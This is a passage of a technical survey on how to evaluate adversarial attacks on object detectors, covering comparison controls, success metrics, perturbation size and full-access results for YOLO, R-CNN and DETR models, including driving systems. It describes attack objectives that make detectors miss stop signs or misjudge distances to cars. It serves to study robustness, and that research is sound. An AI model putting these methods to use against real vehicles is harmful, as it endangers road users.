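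## Setting up a fair comparison and measuring success

A fair comparison of two detectors requires more than running the same PGD attack on both. The detectors may have been trained on different images or process the street frame at different sizes. The result also depends on what the evaluator counts as a success.

### What to hold fixed

The first seven rows of the table list settings to keep equal for all detectors. The last three list extra tests that help show whether a difference between detectors is real.

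| Control | How neglect shows in the results |
|---|---|
| Training data | A detector looks robust because its training images resembled the test images |
| Class list | The same wrong label counts as a mislabelled object in one test and a missing object in another |
| Input size | The ranking changes when the evaluator runs the detectors at another resolution |
| Model size | A gap between generations shrinks once the evaluator compares models of similar size |
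| Confidence threshold | Success rates differ although the mAP figures agree |
| Perturbation budget | Every detector fails completely, or none is affected much |
| Number of attack steps | The ranking reverses when the attack runs longer |
| Random noise of equal size | A drop that any noise would cause passes for the effect of the attack |
| Repeated runs | A difference disappears with other images or another random start |
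| An attack fitted to each model | A detector resists the common attack but fails under a slightly different one |

Training data can greatly affect a detector's robustness even when its design stays the same. When Winter and colleagues fine-tuned YOLOv3 on ordinary VOC images, none of them attacked, its mAP under EBAD rose from 22.0 to 48.7, while its mAP on clean images stayed at 75.8. Two model generations trained on different images could differ by as much because of their training data.

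Ideally, the evaluator would train every detector on the same images. That takes a lot of compute, so most people download trained weights, which makes the exact file important. Nguyen and colleagues point out that software frameworks supply different weights for the same architecture and sometimes update them. They took all their weights from one release of MMDetection, a widely used collection of detectors. Mixing files can turn a full-access attack into a transfer attack without anyone noticing. Winter and colleagues tested images perturbed with the untargeted TOG attack on two implementations of YOLOv3. The version that came with the TOG code fell from 78.7 to 1.9 mAP, but MMDetection's version fell only from 75.8 to 59.5.

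When the training and test sets have different classes, as COCO and VOC do, the choice of which classes to keep affects how errors are counted. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* ran COCO-trained detectors on VOC images and kept only detections from the VOC classes. If an attack makes the detector label a car as a truck, which is not a VOC class, this rule removes the box and the car counts as missing. If all COCO classes were kept, the car would count as mislabelled.

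A larger input gives the attacker more pixel values to change, four times as many at 1280 by 1280 as at 640 by 640. It also makes distant signs larger, which may help the detector. An evaluator should therefore test all detectors at one common size and, if they were designed for different sizes, also test each at its own. The evaluator should add the perturbation after scaling the image, or measure it again after scaling, because scaling can weaken it, as it did with AFOG.

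Model size has no simple effect on robustness. Nguyen and colleagues tested the same perturbed images on four sizes of RTMDet, a fast single-stage detector. Their mAP fell by 8.5%, 9.8%, 7.4% and 7.5%, in order from the smallest model to the largest. A two-point gap in this drop between a small model of one generation and a large model of another is therefore weak evidence that the generations differ in robustness.

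Using the same confidence threshold for every detector can also be misleading. YOLOv3 multiplies objectness by the class score, while YOLOv8 uses the class score alone, so a threshold of 0.25 may be strict for one and loose for the other. One solution is to set each detector's threshold so that all of them return the same number of false boxes per clean image. The choice of threshold affects success rates and counts of false boxes, but has little effect on mAP.

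The perturbation budget, ε, should be small enough that differences in robustness remain visible. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a pair of benchmarks for segmentation models and detectors, reports that attacks with ε = 8 made almost all the segmentation models fail completely, so those results could not show which models were more robust. Testing at several budgets, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, avoids this problem and shows whether the ranking depends on the budget.

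The number of attack steps can change how detectors rank. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, YOLOv3 looks slightly more robust than Faster R-CNN after one step of the untargeted TOG attack but slightly less robust after ten. Faster R-CNN lost 16.9% of its mAP after one step and 55.6% after ten, while YOLOv3 lost 14.8% and 58.9%. (The paper reports 60.2% for YOLOv3 after ten steps, but its own mAP values give 58.9%.)

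More steps do not always lower mAP further. With Faster R-CNN as its only source model, EBAD reduced that detector's mAP by 24.3% after one round and by 22.4% after ten. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the average change to a pixel value shrank from about 10 to about 5 over the rounds. EBAD is designed to produce a false label, so the extra rounds may have served that goal without lowering mAP further. To check whether an attack has run long enough, an evaluator should look at the attack's own loss as well as mAP.

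### Noise, repeated runs and fitted attacks

A detector may lose accuracy under any change to its input, crafted or not. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added random noise with a limit of 10 to the same images they used to test transferred EBAD perturbations. The table shows the relative drop in mAP for three detectors that they did not use to compute the perturbations.

| Detector | Random noise | Transferred attack |
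|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 backbone | 5.3% | 15.1% |
| DETR, ResNet-50 backbone | 5.5% | 16.6% |
| Grounding DINO, Swin-B backbone | 2.5% | 4.1% |

For Grounding DINO, a recent detector that also takes text as input, noise alone caused a drop more than half as large as the attack's 4.1%. The attack's drop is therefore weak evidence that the crafted pattern transferred, which a reader could not tell without the noise column.

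"Noise of equal size" needs a definition too. Noise drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 changes a value by 5 on average, while noise that is always −10 or 10 changes it by 10, even though both have the same maximum. A good control matches both the average and the maximum size of the attack's changes.

Repeated runs show how much of a difference is due to chance. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, EBAD's success rates against two single-stage detectors, RetinaNet and FoveaBox, were 53.2% and 47.2% at a budget of 10, 66.9% and 68.0% at 20, and 78.9% and 76.8% at 30. With 500 test images, a success rate near 67% has a margin of error of about four points either way, so the changes in which detector was easier to attack are probably due to chance.

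The choice of images can matter even more. In two experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, EBAD with full access to Faster R-CNN reduced mAP by 22.4% on all 5,000 COCO validation images and by 17.4% on a random 500 of them. The runs may have differed in other ways, but a five-point gap is larger than many published differences between detectors. The evaluator should test every detector on the same images, and can then resample those images many times to estimate how much the difference between two detectors varies. If the claim is about a design rather than one set of trained weights, the evaluator should also train each design more than once.

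Researchers disagree more about whether to fit the attack to each model. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses PGD and the closely related basic iterative method (BIM) on all 61 of its detectors. It argues that fairness requires attacks that work on every architecture without adaptation, and that the attacks need not be the strongest possible because a benchmark measures relative robustness. Using the same attacks on every model makes a large comparison feasible, but an attack can be strong against one model and weak against another, and then the relative results are wrong too.

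In EBAD, for example, adding the losses of two source models, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, without balancing them made the chosen false label appear in 27.9% of attempts on Faster R-CNN and 91.5% on YOLOv3. YOLOv3's loss was nearly 60 times as large, so the attack worked mostly on YOLOv3. Balancing the losses changed the rates to 71.1% and 85.7%, shrinking the gap from 64 points to 15 without any change to the detectors. PGD on a single detector avoids this problem because taking the sign of the gradient removes the overall scale, but the classification and localization terms inside the detector's loss can still be out of balance.

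A sensible compromise is to report results for the same attack on every detector, then for an attack fitted to each one. To fit the attack, the evaluator tries a few losses, step sizes and random starts on each detector (and both heads of YOLO26) and keeps the most damaging result. Every detector should get the same number of tries, because extra tries can make a detector look weaker than the others.

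### Counting successes

Suppose the test images contain 100 labelled objects, and the detector finds 90 of them with the right label before the attack. Afterwards 60 of those 90 still have a box. Of these, 45 have the right label, 6 have the false label that the attacker chose and 9 have some other wrong label. The attack success rate can then be any of the following:

| What counts as a success | Objects | Share of the 90 |
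|---|---|---|
| The object is no longer correct | 45 | 50% |
| The object has vanished | 30 | 33% |
| The object has a wrong label | 15 | 17% |
| The object has the chosen wrong label | 6 | 7% |

All four describe the same detector under the same attack. The denominator can also change the figure. Dividing all objects that are wrong after the attack by 100 gives a rate of 55%, but this includes 10 objects that were already wrong before the attack. Counting mislabelled objects only among those that still have a box gives 15 out of 60, or 25%.

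Counting by image can give still other success rates. If the 100 objects are spread evenly over 20 images, and an image counts as a success when at least one object vanishes, the 30 missing objects could produce a rate of 30% or 100%. The rate is 30% if they are all in six images and 100% if every image is missing at least one. Nguyen and colleagues report that for the patch attack DPAttack, an image counts only if every box in it disappears. They left success rates out of their own evaluation because each paper defines them differently.

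EBAD's rate is also per image, but for a single object. The experimenters pick one detected object at random and a false label that the detector has not given to anything in the clean image, so that an object already in the scene cannot count as a success. The attack succeeds if the detector then reports a box with that label whose IoU with the chosen object is above 0.3. This threshold is lenient about position. A 100-pixel-wide box around the silver car could sit 50 pixels too far to the right and still count, since its IoU would be 0.33, but it would fail at the more common threshold of 0.5.

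Success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. EBAD may test up to five versions of an image on the target, and it needs only one to succeed. Against RetinaNet, at a perturbation budget of 10, balancing the source models without using the target gave a success rate of 30.9%. Using up to five tries on the target to tune the weights given to the source models raised the rate to 53.2%. A table that compares attacks with different numbers of tries should state how many each was allowed.

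Two other attacks define success in very specific terms. Winter and colleagues report that ASC, which hides objects by changing pixels along their outlines, uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that depends on the detector. ShiftAttack, which moves boxes off their objects, counts an object as a success only if no correct box remains but a poorly placed box with the same label does. In the example of 100 objects, an object whose box moved this way would probably count as vanished.

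### Measuring the drop in mAP

mAP does not require a definition of success, and evaluators can use it for any detector. The absolute drop is the clean mAP minus the mAP under attack, in points. The relative drop divides this by the clean mAP:

$$\text{relative drop} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{mAP}_{attacked}}{\text{mAP}_{clean}}\right) \times 100\%$$

Absolute and relative drops in mAP can rank the same detectors differently. In Nguyen and colleagues' ten-step TOG test, Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 58.1 to 25.8 and YOLOv3's from 52.8 to 21.7. Faster R-CNN lost more points (32.3 against 31.1), but YOLOv3 lost a larger share of its original mAP (58.9% against 55.6%). Faster R-CNN also had the higher mAP after the attack, which may matter most to someone choosing a detector. Reporting mAP before and after the attack lets readers calculate either measure.

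Newer detectors usually start from a higher clean mAP, so they may score higher under attack without being any better at resisting it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest borrowing a measure from image classification, effective robustness:

$$\rho = \text{mAP}_{attacked} - \beta(\text{mAP}_{clean})$$

Here β is a curve, fitted across many detectors, that predicts mAP under attack from clean mAP. If detectors with a clean mAP of 55 typically score 24 under a given attack, one that scores 30 has an effective robustness of 6. The result depends on which detectors are used to fit the curve, and a handful is too few to fit it reliably.

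With several attacks, an evaluator can report the average or the worst result. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* uses the worst and puts the main settings into the name of the measure:

$$\ell_\infty\text{-ReM}^{\,8}_{\,20}$$

In the label, ReM stands for reliability measure, which is the lowest mAP under any of the attacks, and ℓ∞ means that the limit applies to each pixel value separately. The budget ε is 8 and the attack takes 20 steps. The benchmark stops at 20 steps because earlier work on various tasks found that number sufficient, especially for relative comparisons. The label leaves out the step size, the loss and the input size, but it prevents accidental comparisons between, for example, a 10-step result at ε = 4 and a 20-step result at ε = 8.

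### Separating missed objects from wrong labels

mAP falls when objects vanish, when they get the wrong label and when false boxes outrank correct ones. To separate these causes, Winter and colleagues add two measures to their benchmark.

The first, AP_loc, is average precision with all classes merged into one. A car labelled as a truck counts as correct if its box is good enough, so AP_loc mostly reflects whether the detector finds objects at all. The classification success ratio (CSR) is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds with the right class:

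$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\text{labelled objects found with the right class}}{\text{all labelled objects}}$$

For each labelled object, the evaluator takes the most confident box that overlaps it well enough and checks its class. If a car has a "truck" box with confidence 0.8 and a "car" box with confidence 0.6, the car counts as wrongly classified. Winter and colleagues set the IoU threshold for both measures at 0.5.

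In the example of 100 objects, CSR falls from 90% to 45%, assuming that none of the ten initially wrong objects becomes correct. These counts are not enough to calculate AP_loc, which also depends on confidence scores and false boxes.

Localization failures affect CSR, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them. Its denominator includes objects that have no box, so an attack that hid 45 of the 90 correct objects and changed no labels would also lower CSR to 45%. An evaluator can isolate labelling errors by dividing by the number of objects that still have a box. This gives 75% (45 of 60 objects) in the worked example and 100% in the case with only hidden objects.

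AP_loc and CSR are most useful together. The mislabelling attack EBAD reduced YOLOv3's CSR by 51.0% and its AP_loc by only 19.5% in relative terms. Under the untargeted OSFD, YOLOv3 still found 25.6% of the objects with the right class, but its AP_loc was 5.2%. This is possible only if many false boxes ranked above the correct ones.

Neither measure is a good count of false boxes, though. The fabrication attack PhantomSponges lowered YOLOv3's AP_loc by only 10.1%, perhaps because its false boxes ranked below most of the correct ones. An evaluator therefore needs to count false boxes separately for fabrication attacks.

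Papers often use the false-positive rate, but with two formulas. Winter and colleagues divide the number of false boxes by the number of all boxes, while Nguyen and colleagues divide it by the sum of false positives and true negatives. In detection, a true negative would be an object that is neither in the image nor in the output, and there is no natural way to count those.

The percentage of returned boxes that are false can rise even if the attack creates no new ones. If a detector returns 90 correct boxes and 10 false ones, 10% are false. If an attack then removes 45 of the correct boxes and changes nothing else, 10 of the remaining 55 are false, or 18%. The number of false boxes per image, at a stated confidence threshold, is easier to interpret.

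### How large the perturbation really is

Two attacks "at ε = 10" may change an image by very different amounts. In EBAD, ε is a strict limit on the final change to any pixel value. Cai and colleagues use ε in their formula for CAA's step size and state the limits on the total change separately, as 10, 20 and 30. Winter and colleagues also describe CAA's ε as a limit on each step. They set it to 10 and found that the largest change averaged 43.5. With ε = 5, the largest change from OSFD was 7.

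The next table gives Winter and colleagues' measurements, averaged over the VOC 2007 test images. L2 is the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so it reflects the total size of the perturbation. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures how different two images look by passing both through a network trained on image classification and computing the distance between their features. A value of 0 means the features are identical.

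| Attack and setting | Largest change | L2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| OSFD on YOLOv3, ε = 5 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.19 to 0.20 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.40 |

OSFD has the smallest maximum change of any attack in the benchmark, but its LPIPS of 0.19 (0.20 in the paper's appendix) is well above the 0.11 of EBAD at ε = 10. The maximum change of CAA at ε = 10 is over four times EBAD's, but its L2 and LPIPS are only slightly higher, so the very large changes probably affect few pixels. Winter and colleagues conclude that the maximum change is a poor guide to what people see, and that LPIPS is the best of the measures they tried.

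Image scaling complicates the OSFD comparison. OSFD scales the image during the attack, and Winter and colleagues measured the largest change to any pixel value at that size, but computed L2 and LPIPS after scaling the image back. VOC images are at most 500 pixels on a side, so they have at most 750,000 values across three color channels. If none of these had changed by more than 7, L2 could not exceed 7 × √750,000, or about 6,060. The measured average is 8,256, so the limit of 7 no longer held in the images used to compute LPIPS.

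Scaling an image and then scaling it back also blurs fine detail, which may increase LPIPS, so some of OSFD's 0.19 could come from the scaling. Measuring LPIPS on clean images put through the same scaling would show how much. LPIPS may also overstate how visible OSFD's changes are to a person, because OSFD is designed to distort a network's features and LPIPS is a distance between such features.

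Winter and colleagues looked at examples and found perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2 hard to see and those above 0.3 visible, though they stress that this is only an observation. LPIPS also varies between images. For CAA at ε = 30, it averages 0.31 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so some images look almost untouched while others are plainly damaged.

A strict per-pixel limit works well for comparing detectors under a single attack because everyone can check it. To compare attacks, the evaluator should adjust each attack's settings until the measured L2 or LPIPS is about equal across attacks. Matching ε in their configuration files does not achieve this.

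### What a report must state

The table is a sample record for one detector in an untargeted test. It has enough detail for someone else to repeat the test or decide whether another paper's figures are comparable.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | YOLOv8m; file name, software release and download date; trained on COCO; clean mAP at IoU 0.5 and averaged over 0.5 to 0.95 |
| Images and classes | All 5,000 COCO 2017 validation images; all 80 classes |
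| Image preparation | Scaled to 640 by 640 before the attack and not afterwards; pixel values rounded to whole numbers |
| Attack | PGD with full access, raising the whole training loss; ε = 8; 40 steps of size 1; three random starts, with the most damaging result kept |
| Measured change | Largest change, L2 and LPIPS at 640 by 640, each with its average and spread |
| Scoring | IoU of at least 0.5; confidence of at least 0.25 for all counts of objects and boxes |
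| Results | mAP under attack; number of objects correct before the attack, and how many of those still have a box and the right label; false boxes per image |
| Controls | mAP under random noise of equal size; range over repeated runs; mAP after 80 steps; result of the fitted attack |

For a transfer attack, the record must also include the source models and how many times the attacker could query the target model. For a targeted attack, it must include the rule for choosing the false label and the number of objects that received it.

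Raw counts are more useful than any single percentage. In the worked example, readers can compute all four rates from the counts of 90, 60, 45 and 6, but they couldn't recover the 33% or the 17% from a paper that reported only "50% success". Publishing the perturbed images, saved without compression, is better still, because other researchers can apply a different IoU threshold or test a newer detector on the same images.

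## Results when the attacker has full access to the detector

Attacks with full access are the most direct test of whether newer detectors are more robust than older ones, because the results do not depend on the choice of a source model.

### Accuracy with and without an attack

The broadest full-access comparison is DetecBench, the detection half of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*. Its 61 trained models cover about 35 designs, from Faster R-CNN to MM Grounding DINO, a January 2024 detector that finds objects from a text description. The attacks are FGSM, BIM and PGD, all untargeted with ε = 8. BIM and PGD both take 20 steps of about 2.5 each, but BIM starts from the clean image and PGD from a random point within ε of it. The benchmark plots the attack results for models trained on COCO and provides the individual evaluations alongside its code.

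Clean accuracy has risen over the years, but accuracy under attack has not risen as much. The paper's discussion of its plots describes a weak positive correlation between the two, while its conclusions and summary table report none. Either way, clean mAP is a poor predictor of mAP under a 20-step attack.

With FGSM, mAP after the attack is much more closely related to clean mAP. Most detectors with a higher clean mAP also have a higher mAP after the single step. A weak attack can produce this pattern even when the detectors are equally robust. Suppose one detector has a clean mAP of 40 and another 55, and the attack removes a third of each. They fall to about 27 and 37, so the more accurate detector still leads. After a strong attack, both may be close to zero, and the initial lead hardly matters. Using only FGSM could therefore make newer detectors look more robust when they are only more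 accurate on clean images.

The table gives the benchmark's findings on design.

| Design feature | On clean images | Under the 20-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer backbone instead of a convolutional one | Slightly better | Slightly better |
| Object queries, as in DETR and its successors | Highest accuracy | No advantage, except for a few models with a large Swin backbone |
| More weights | Moderately better | Moderately better |

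Five of the newer designs (MM Grounding DINO, DDQ-DETR, GLIP, DINO and RTMDet) do well both on clean images and under attack, but only with a large backbone. The claim about MM Grounding DINO is doubtful, because the paper later explains that limited computing resources prevented attacks on that model. The backbone can also make a large difference within one design. TOOD, a single-stage detector from 2021, is relatively robust with the transformer backbone Swin but among the least robust detectors with the convolutional backbone ConvNeXt.

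The benchmark's model list dates Conditional DETR to September 2023, but its bibliography gives 2021. In a field this young, a two-year difference can put a model in a different generation, so it is worth checking the dates before plotting these results by year.

Twenty steps may also be too few for some designs. Mask2Former, a segmentation model that uses queries much as DETR does, looked slightly more robust than its competitors under the benchmark's usual PGD attack. The researchers then attacked Mask2Former and SegFormer, another segmentation model, with 40 steps at the smaller budget of ε = 2. Mask2Former scored 0.35% and SegFormer 3.8% on the standard segmentation measure, so they concluded that Mask2Former was harder to attack but not more robust. The reported attacks on detectors stop at 20 steps and ε = 8, so the apparent robustness of DINO or DDQ-DETR could have the same explanation.

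### Which part of the loss does the damage

The attacks in DetecBench raise each detector's whole training loss. In an older experiment on the 2020 detector YOLOv4, Choi and Tian (2022, *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*) attacked the localization, classification and objectness losses separately and then together. They trained one model on KITTI, a driving dataset, with the classes car, cyclist and pedestrian, and another on the COCO images that show any of eight traffic classes, such as buses, traffic lights and stop signs. The clean mAP at an IoU of 0.5 was 80.1 on KITTI and 66.1 on the COCO subset. The table shows how many mAP points each attack removed at ε = 8, with ten steps of size 1 for PGD.

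| Loss that the attacker raised | KITTI, FGSM | KITTI, PGD | COCO traffic, FGSM | COCO traffic, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | 10.4 | 10.7 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Classification | 9.7 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Objectness | 27.3 | 55.8 | 12.5 | 47.1 |
| All three | 22.0 | 55.5 | 12.3 | 46.9 |

The objectness attack, run with PGD, removed 42.6 of the 80.1 points on KITTI even at ε = 2. The other two attacks did little more damage with ten steps than with one, which suggests that they were limited by their objectives rather than by the number of steps. Choi and Tian report no random-noise control, so some of the roughly ten points that these two attacks removed on KITTI may be damage that any perturbation of that size would cause.

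They suggest that objectness matters so much because the box and the class both depend on it. As evidence, they computed many perturbations of one KITTI image and plotted them with t-SNE, which places similar items close together on a flat map. The perturbations from the objectness loss partly overlapped with both other groups, which did not overlap with each other. This evidence is weak because t-SNE can distort distances and the plot covers only one image.

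The loss formulas provide a simpler explanation. In YOLOv4, the classification and localization losses include only candidates that match a real object, perhaps a few dozen in a street frame. The objectness loss also includes the thousands of background candidates. Only an attack on objectness can therefore directly increase its target loss by making the detector find objects in road and sky. In Choi and Tian's example images, this attack produced many more false boxes than the attacks on the other two losses.

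Their headline figure, that the objectness attack is 45.17% more effective on KITTI, is the difference in points between the objectness and localization attacks (55.83 − 10.66). The objectness attack gains only 0.35 points over an ordinary PGD attack on the whole loss. For an evaluator testing a YOLOv4 model, attacking the whole loss with enough steps is therefore almost as effective as targeting objectness.

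The weak result for classification does not apply to YOLOv8 and later versions, which have no objectness loss and use the class loss to train predictions of both whether an object is present and what class it belongs to.

### From YOLOv3 to YOLOv4

False boxes also matter in video, where driving systems use a tracker to link the detections in successive frames and follow each vehicle. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, tested whether a tracker can absorb the errors of an attacked detector. They paired YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with four trackers on seven maps of CARLA, a driving simulator, and raised the following loss:

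$$L = \frac{\sum_i \sigma(c_i)\,\sigma(p_i)}{\sum_i \big[\sigma(w_i)\,\sigma(h_i)\big]^2}$$

Here *c* is a candidate's confidence, *p* its class probability, and *w* and *h* its width and height. The function σ maps each value to a number between 0 and 1. Raising *L* increases the detector's confidence in every candidate and shrinks the boxes, so NMS removes fewer of them. The budget was ε = 8, and the attacker updated the perturbation once per frame for 300 frames.

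One of their measures, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), is

$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{\text{missed objects} + \text{false objects} + \text{identity switches}}{\text{real objects}}$$

MOTA can be negative because the number of false objects has no upper limit. In the worst case, with YOLOv3, it fell to −772.6%. For a road with ten vehicles, that is about 87 errors per frame, and most must be false objects because the detector can miss at most ten vehicles.

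Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) combines detection accuracy with the accuracy of the links between frames. For YOLOv3, it fell from 53–56% to 15–17%, depending on the tracker. For YOLOv4, it fell to 25–27%. The trackers could not compensate for either detector's errors, but YOLOv4 performed better, with fewer and larger false boxes.

This is one of the few direct comparisons of neighbouring YOLO generations, and it has two weaknesses. The attacker took only one step per frame, so the first frames contained few false boxes, and Wu and colleagues expect more steps per frame to do more damage. The loss also favours small boxes, which gives the attack an advantage against a detector that readily produces them. A vanishing attack might rank the two detectors differently.

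Wu and colleagues also computed universal perturbations, apparently one for each detector, using 100 iterations on one of the seven maps. These did less damage than perturbations fitted to the current frame. YOLOv3 mostly detected false birds, and YOLOv4 mostly detected false chairs. A driving system that tracks only vehicles would discard both, so a score that counts every class overstates the danger. An attacker could get past this filter by choosing "car" as the false class.

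### One stage or two

A perturbation can make a detector get an object wrong without covering that object. Li and Shafto (2024), in *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks*, imagine someone making a self-driving car miss a stop sign by putting a sticker on a roadside bench. Because the sticker is on the bench, the culprit can claim it is art.

One randomized experiment tested attacks on five detectors trained on COCO. Each attack changed the pixels inside the box of one object to disrupt the detection of another. The two objects were chosen at random from those the detector had identified correctly, and they did not overlap. The attacks, taken from TOG, aimed to make the second object vanish, give it a randomly chosen false label, or cause any error in the image. Each combination of detector, goal and number of steps (up to 200) was tested on 4,000 images. The pixels inside the box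 could take any value, but limiting the change to about 13 on the scale of 0 to 255 reduced success only slightly.

The table shows the odds of a successful attack on each detector relative to YOLOv3, calculated from Li and Shafto's regression results for 200 steps. Odds are successes divided by failures. If an attack succeeded in 40% of attempts on YOLOv3, a value of 0.10 would mean it succeeded in about 6% of attempts on the other detector.

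| Detector | Stages | Vanishing | Mislabelling | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SSD | 1 | 0.97 | 1.43 | 3.07 |
| RetinaNet | 1 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| Faster R-CNN | 2 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.10 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.74 |

Li and Shafto found that vanishing and mislabelling attacks were much harder against both two-stage R-CNN models and the one-stage RetinaNet than against YOLOv3 and SSD. They had expected two-stage detectors to be more robust because these have more loss terms, and a change to one pixel is less likely to push all of them in the direction the attacker wants. They attribute RetinaNet's robustness to its training loss, which gives less weight to easy background examples. But RetinaNet also shared its type of backbone with the R-CNN models, while YOLOv3 and SSD had different ones, so the experiment cannot establish the cause.

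Under the untargeted attack, most of the gap disappears. Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet do not differ significantly from YOLOv3, and only SSD is clearly easier to attack. Li and Shafto nevertheless recommend two-stage detectors as a defence and describe them as more robust than YOLOv3 and SSD against all three attacks, although their regression contradicts this for Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3.

On Faster R-CNN, the untargeted attack had 2.2 times the vanishing attack's odds of disrupting the chosen object, although the vanishing attack was aimed at that object. One reason may be that any error counted as success for the untargeted attack. Li and Shafto suggest another reason, that the more robust detectors fail only when the attacker raises all the loss terms together. If so, part of the two-stage detectors' advantage came from the choice of loss.

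Attacks were more likely to succeed when the detector was less confident about the second object, when the perturbed object was larger and, for every detector and goal, when the two were closer together. Li and Shafto then selected pairs with all three properties: a confidence below 0.5, a perturbed object covering more than a quarter of the image, and a gap of less than a quarter of the image between the two. On these pairs, vanishing and mislabelling attacks succeeded in more than 90% of attempts on YOLOv3 and more than 70% on SSD. The untargeted attack succeeded in more than 60% of attempts on each of the other three detectors. A detector that looks robust when objects are chosen at random can therefore fail most of the time when an attacker chooses them.

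### YOLOv8 and a production driving system

All five of those detectors date from 2018 or earlier. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested YOLOv8 on stop signs, the only class it was set to detect. They also attacked Supercombo, the network in comma.ai's driver-assistance system OpenPilot, by changing the pixels that show the car ahead. Supercombo estimates the distance to that car and plans the driving, so its errors are measured in metres and do not belong in a ranking of detectors.

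The four attacks in the table include Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size. For the last row, Chen and colleagues attacked YOLOv8 with RP2, a method for designing stickers, and Supercombo with CAP-Attack, which updates a patch from frame to frame.

| Attack | YOLOv8, mAP50 on stop signs | Supercombo, average error within 20 m | Supercombo, average error at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|
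| Gaussian noise | 70.5 | 0.3 m | 0.1 m |
| FGSM | 72.7 | 18.3 m | 4.7 m |
| Auto-PGD | 95.1 | 34.5 m | 8.5 m |
| RP2 or CAP-Attack | 89.0 | 29.6 m | 6.8 m |

As expected, noise barely changes Supercombo's distance estimates for nearby cars, a single-step attack changes them a lot, and multi-step attacks change them more. Cars less than 20 metres ahead appear on average 34.5 metres farther away than they do in the clean images, which could delay braking until too late.

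The YOLOv8 results are almost the reverse, with random noise doing the most damage and Auto-PGD, the strongest attack, the least. Chen and colleagues attribute Auto-PGD's weak effect to the single-class task, but that does not explain why FGSM, which uses the same kind of gradient only once, did much more damage. The attacks may have had different budgets, which the paper does not state, or Auto-PGD may have raised a loss that hardly affects detection. Whatever the reason, the mAP of 95.1 under Auto-PGD is not evidence that YOLOv8 is robust, because random noise brought mAP about 25 points lower.

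### What adversarial training gained

Adversarial training might change these results more than a new architecture would. Choi and Tian retrained YOLOv4 on clean images and images perturbed with FGSM at ε = 4. They compared perturbations computed from each of the three losses separately with a combined method, which computes all three perturbations for each image and keeps the one that raises the total loss most. The table gives the mAP under a ten-step PGD attack on objectness, also at ε = 4.

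| Source of the training perturbations | KITTI | COCO traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 28.4 | 22.2 |
| Localization loss | 37.9 | 33.2 |
| Classification loss | 39.3 | 31.7 |
| Whole loss | 39.7 | 34.6 |
| Objectness loss | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Most damaging of the three | 42.3 | 34.8 |

Every version helped. On KITTI, objectness perturbations added 21 points, nearly ten more than whole-loss perturbations. On the COCO subset, the combined method came first, but its 0.2-point lead over the whole loss is too small to mean much without repeated runs. On each dataset, the six models rank in the same order under whole-loss and objectness attacks.

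Choi and Tian suspect that the classification and localization gradients conflict more on KITTI, which would make it better to train on objectness alone there, but they did not test this. They also do not report the clean mAP of the retrained models, so any loss of accuracy on clean images is unknown. Under attack, the best retrained model still scored about 31 points lower than the ordinary model did on clean KITTI images.

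Chen and colleagues retrained YOLOv8 on attacked stop signs and found that the effect depended on which attacks they used for training. Training on RP2 images lowered the mAP50 under FGSM from 72.7 to 40.8. Training on a mixture of all four attacks raised it to 88.6 but lowered the mAP50 under Auto-PGD from 95.1 to 87.9. For the Supercombo network, training on the mixture reduced the average error in estimated distance to nearby cars under Auto-PGD from 34.5 to 5.8 metres. However, it also made the network underestimate the distance to cars 60 to 80 metres away when the images contained Gaussian noise. The average underestimate was 43 metres, which might make a vehicle brake for no reason.

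Chen and colleagues seem to have tested the retrained models on attacked images they had already made, without computing new perturbations from the new weights, so these do not appear to be full-access results. A full-access test would repeat the attack on each retrained model, and might show smaller gains.

### Whether newer detectors hold up better

Full-access results are plentiful for old detectors and sparse for the ones that people now install.

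| Detectors | Full-access results |
|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet | Many models and attacks, including those of *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* and Li and Shafto |
| YOLOv3 | Several attacks and goals, including those of Li and Shafto and Wu and colleagues |
| YOLOv4 | Choi and Tian; Wu and colleagues |
| DETR, Deformable DETR, DINO | Untargeted attacks in *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* |
| YOLOv8 | Chen and colleagues, for stop signs only and with a doubtful Auto-PGD result |
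| YOLOv10, YOLO11, YOLOv12, YOLO26, RT-DETR | None in these five works |

Of these works, only DetecBench includes enough designs to show a trend over time, and the steady rise it shows is in clean accuracy, not robustness. Some newer detectors with large backbones do well under its 20-step attacks, but the same designs with small backbones do not stand out. Of the five detectors Li and Shafto tested, the newest, YOLOv3, was one of the two easiest to attack with a targeted method, while the 2015 Faster R-CNN was among the hardest. YOLOv4 was more robust than YOLOv3 to one fabrication attack in one simulator. These results do not support a general rule that newer detectors are more robust when each faces an attack computed on its own weights.

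These results also do not show that YOLO26 is as fragile as YOLOv4. YOLO26's default head lacks the objectness score and NMS that the most damaging YOLO attacks here were written to exploit. It is not yet known how strong an attack rewritten for that head would be.

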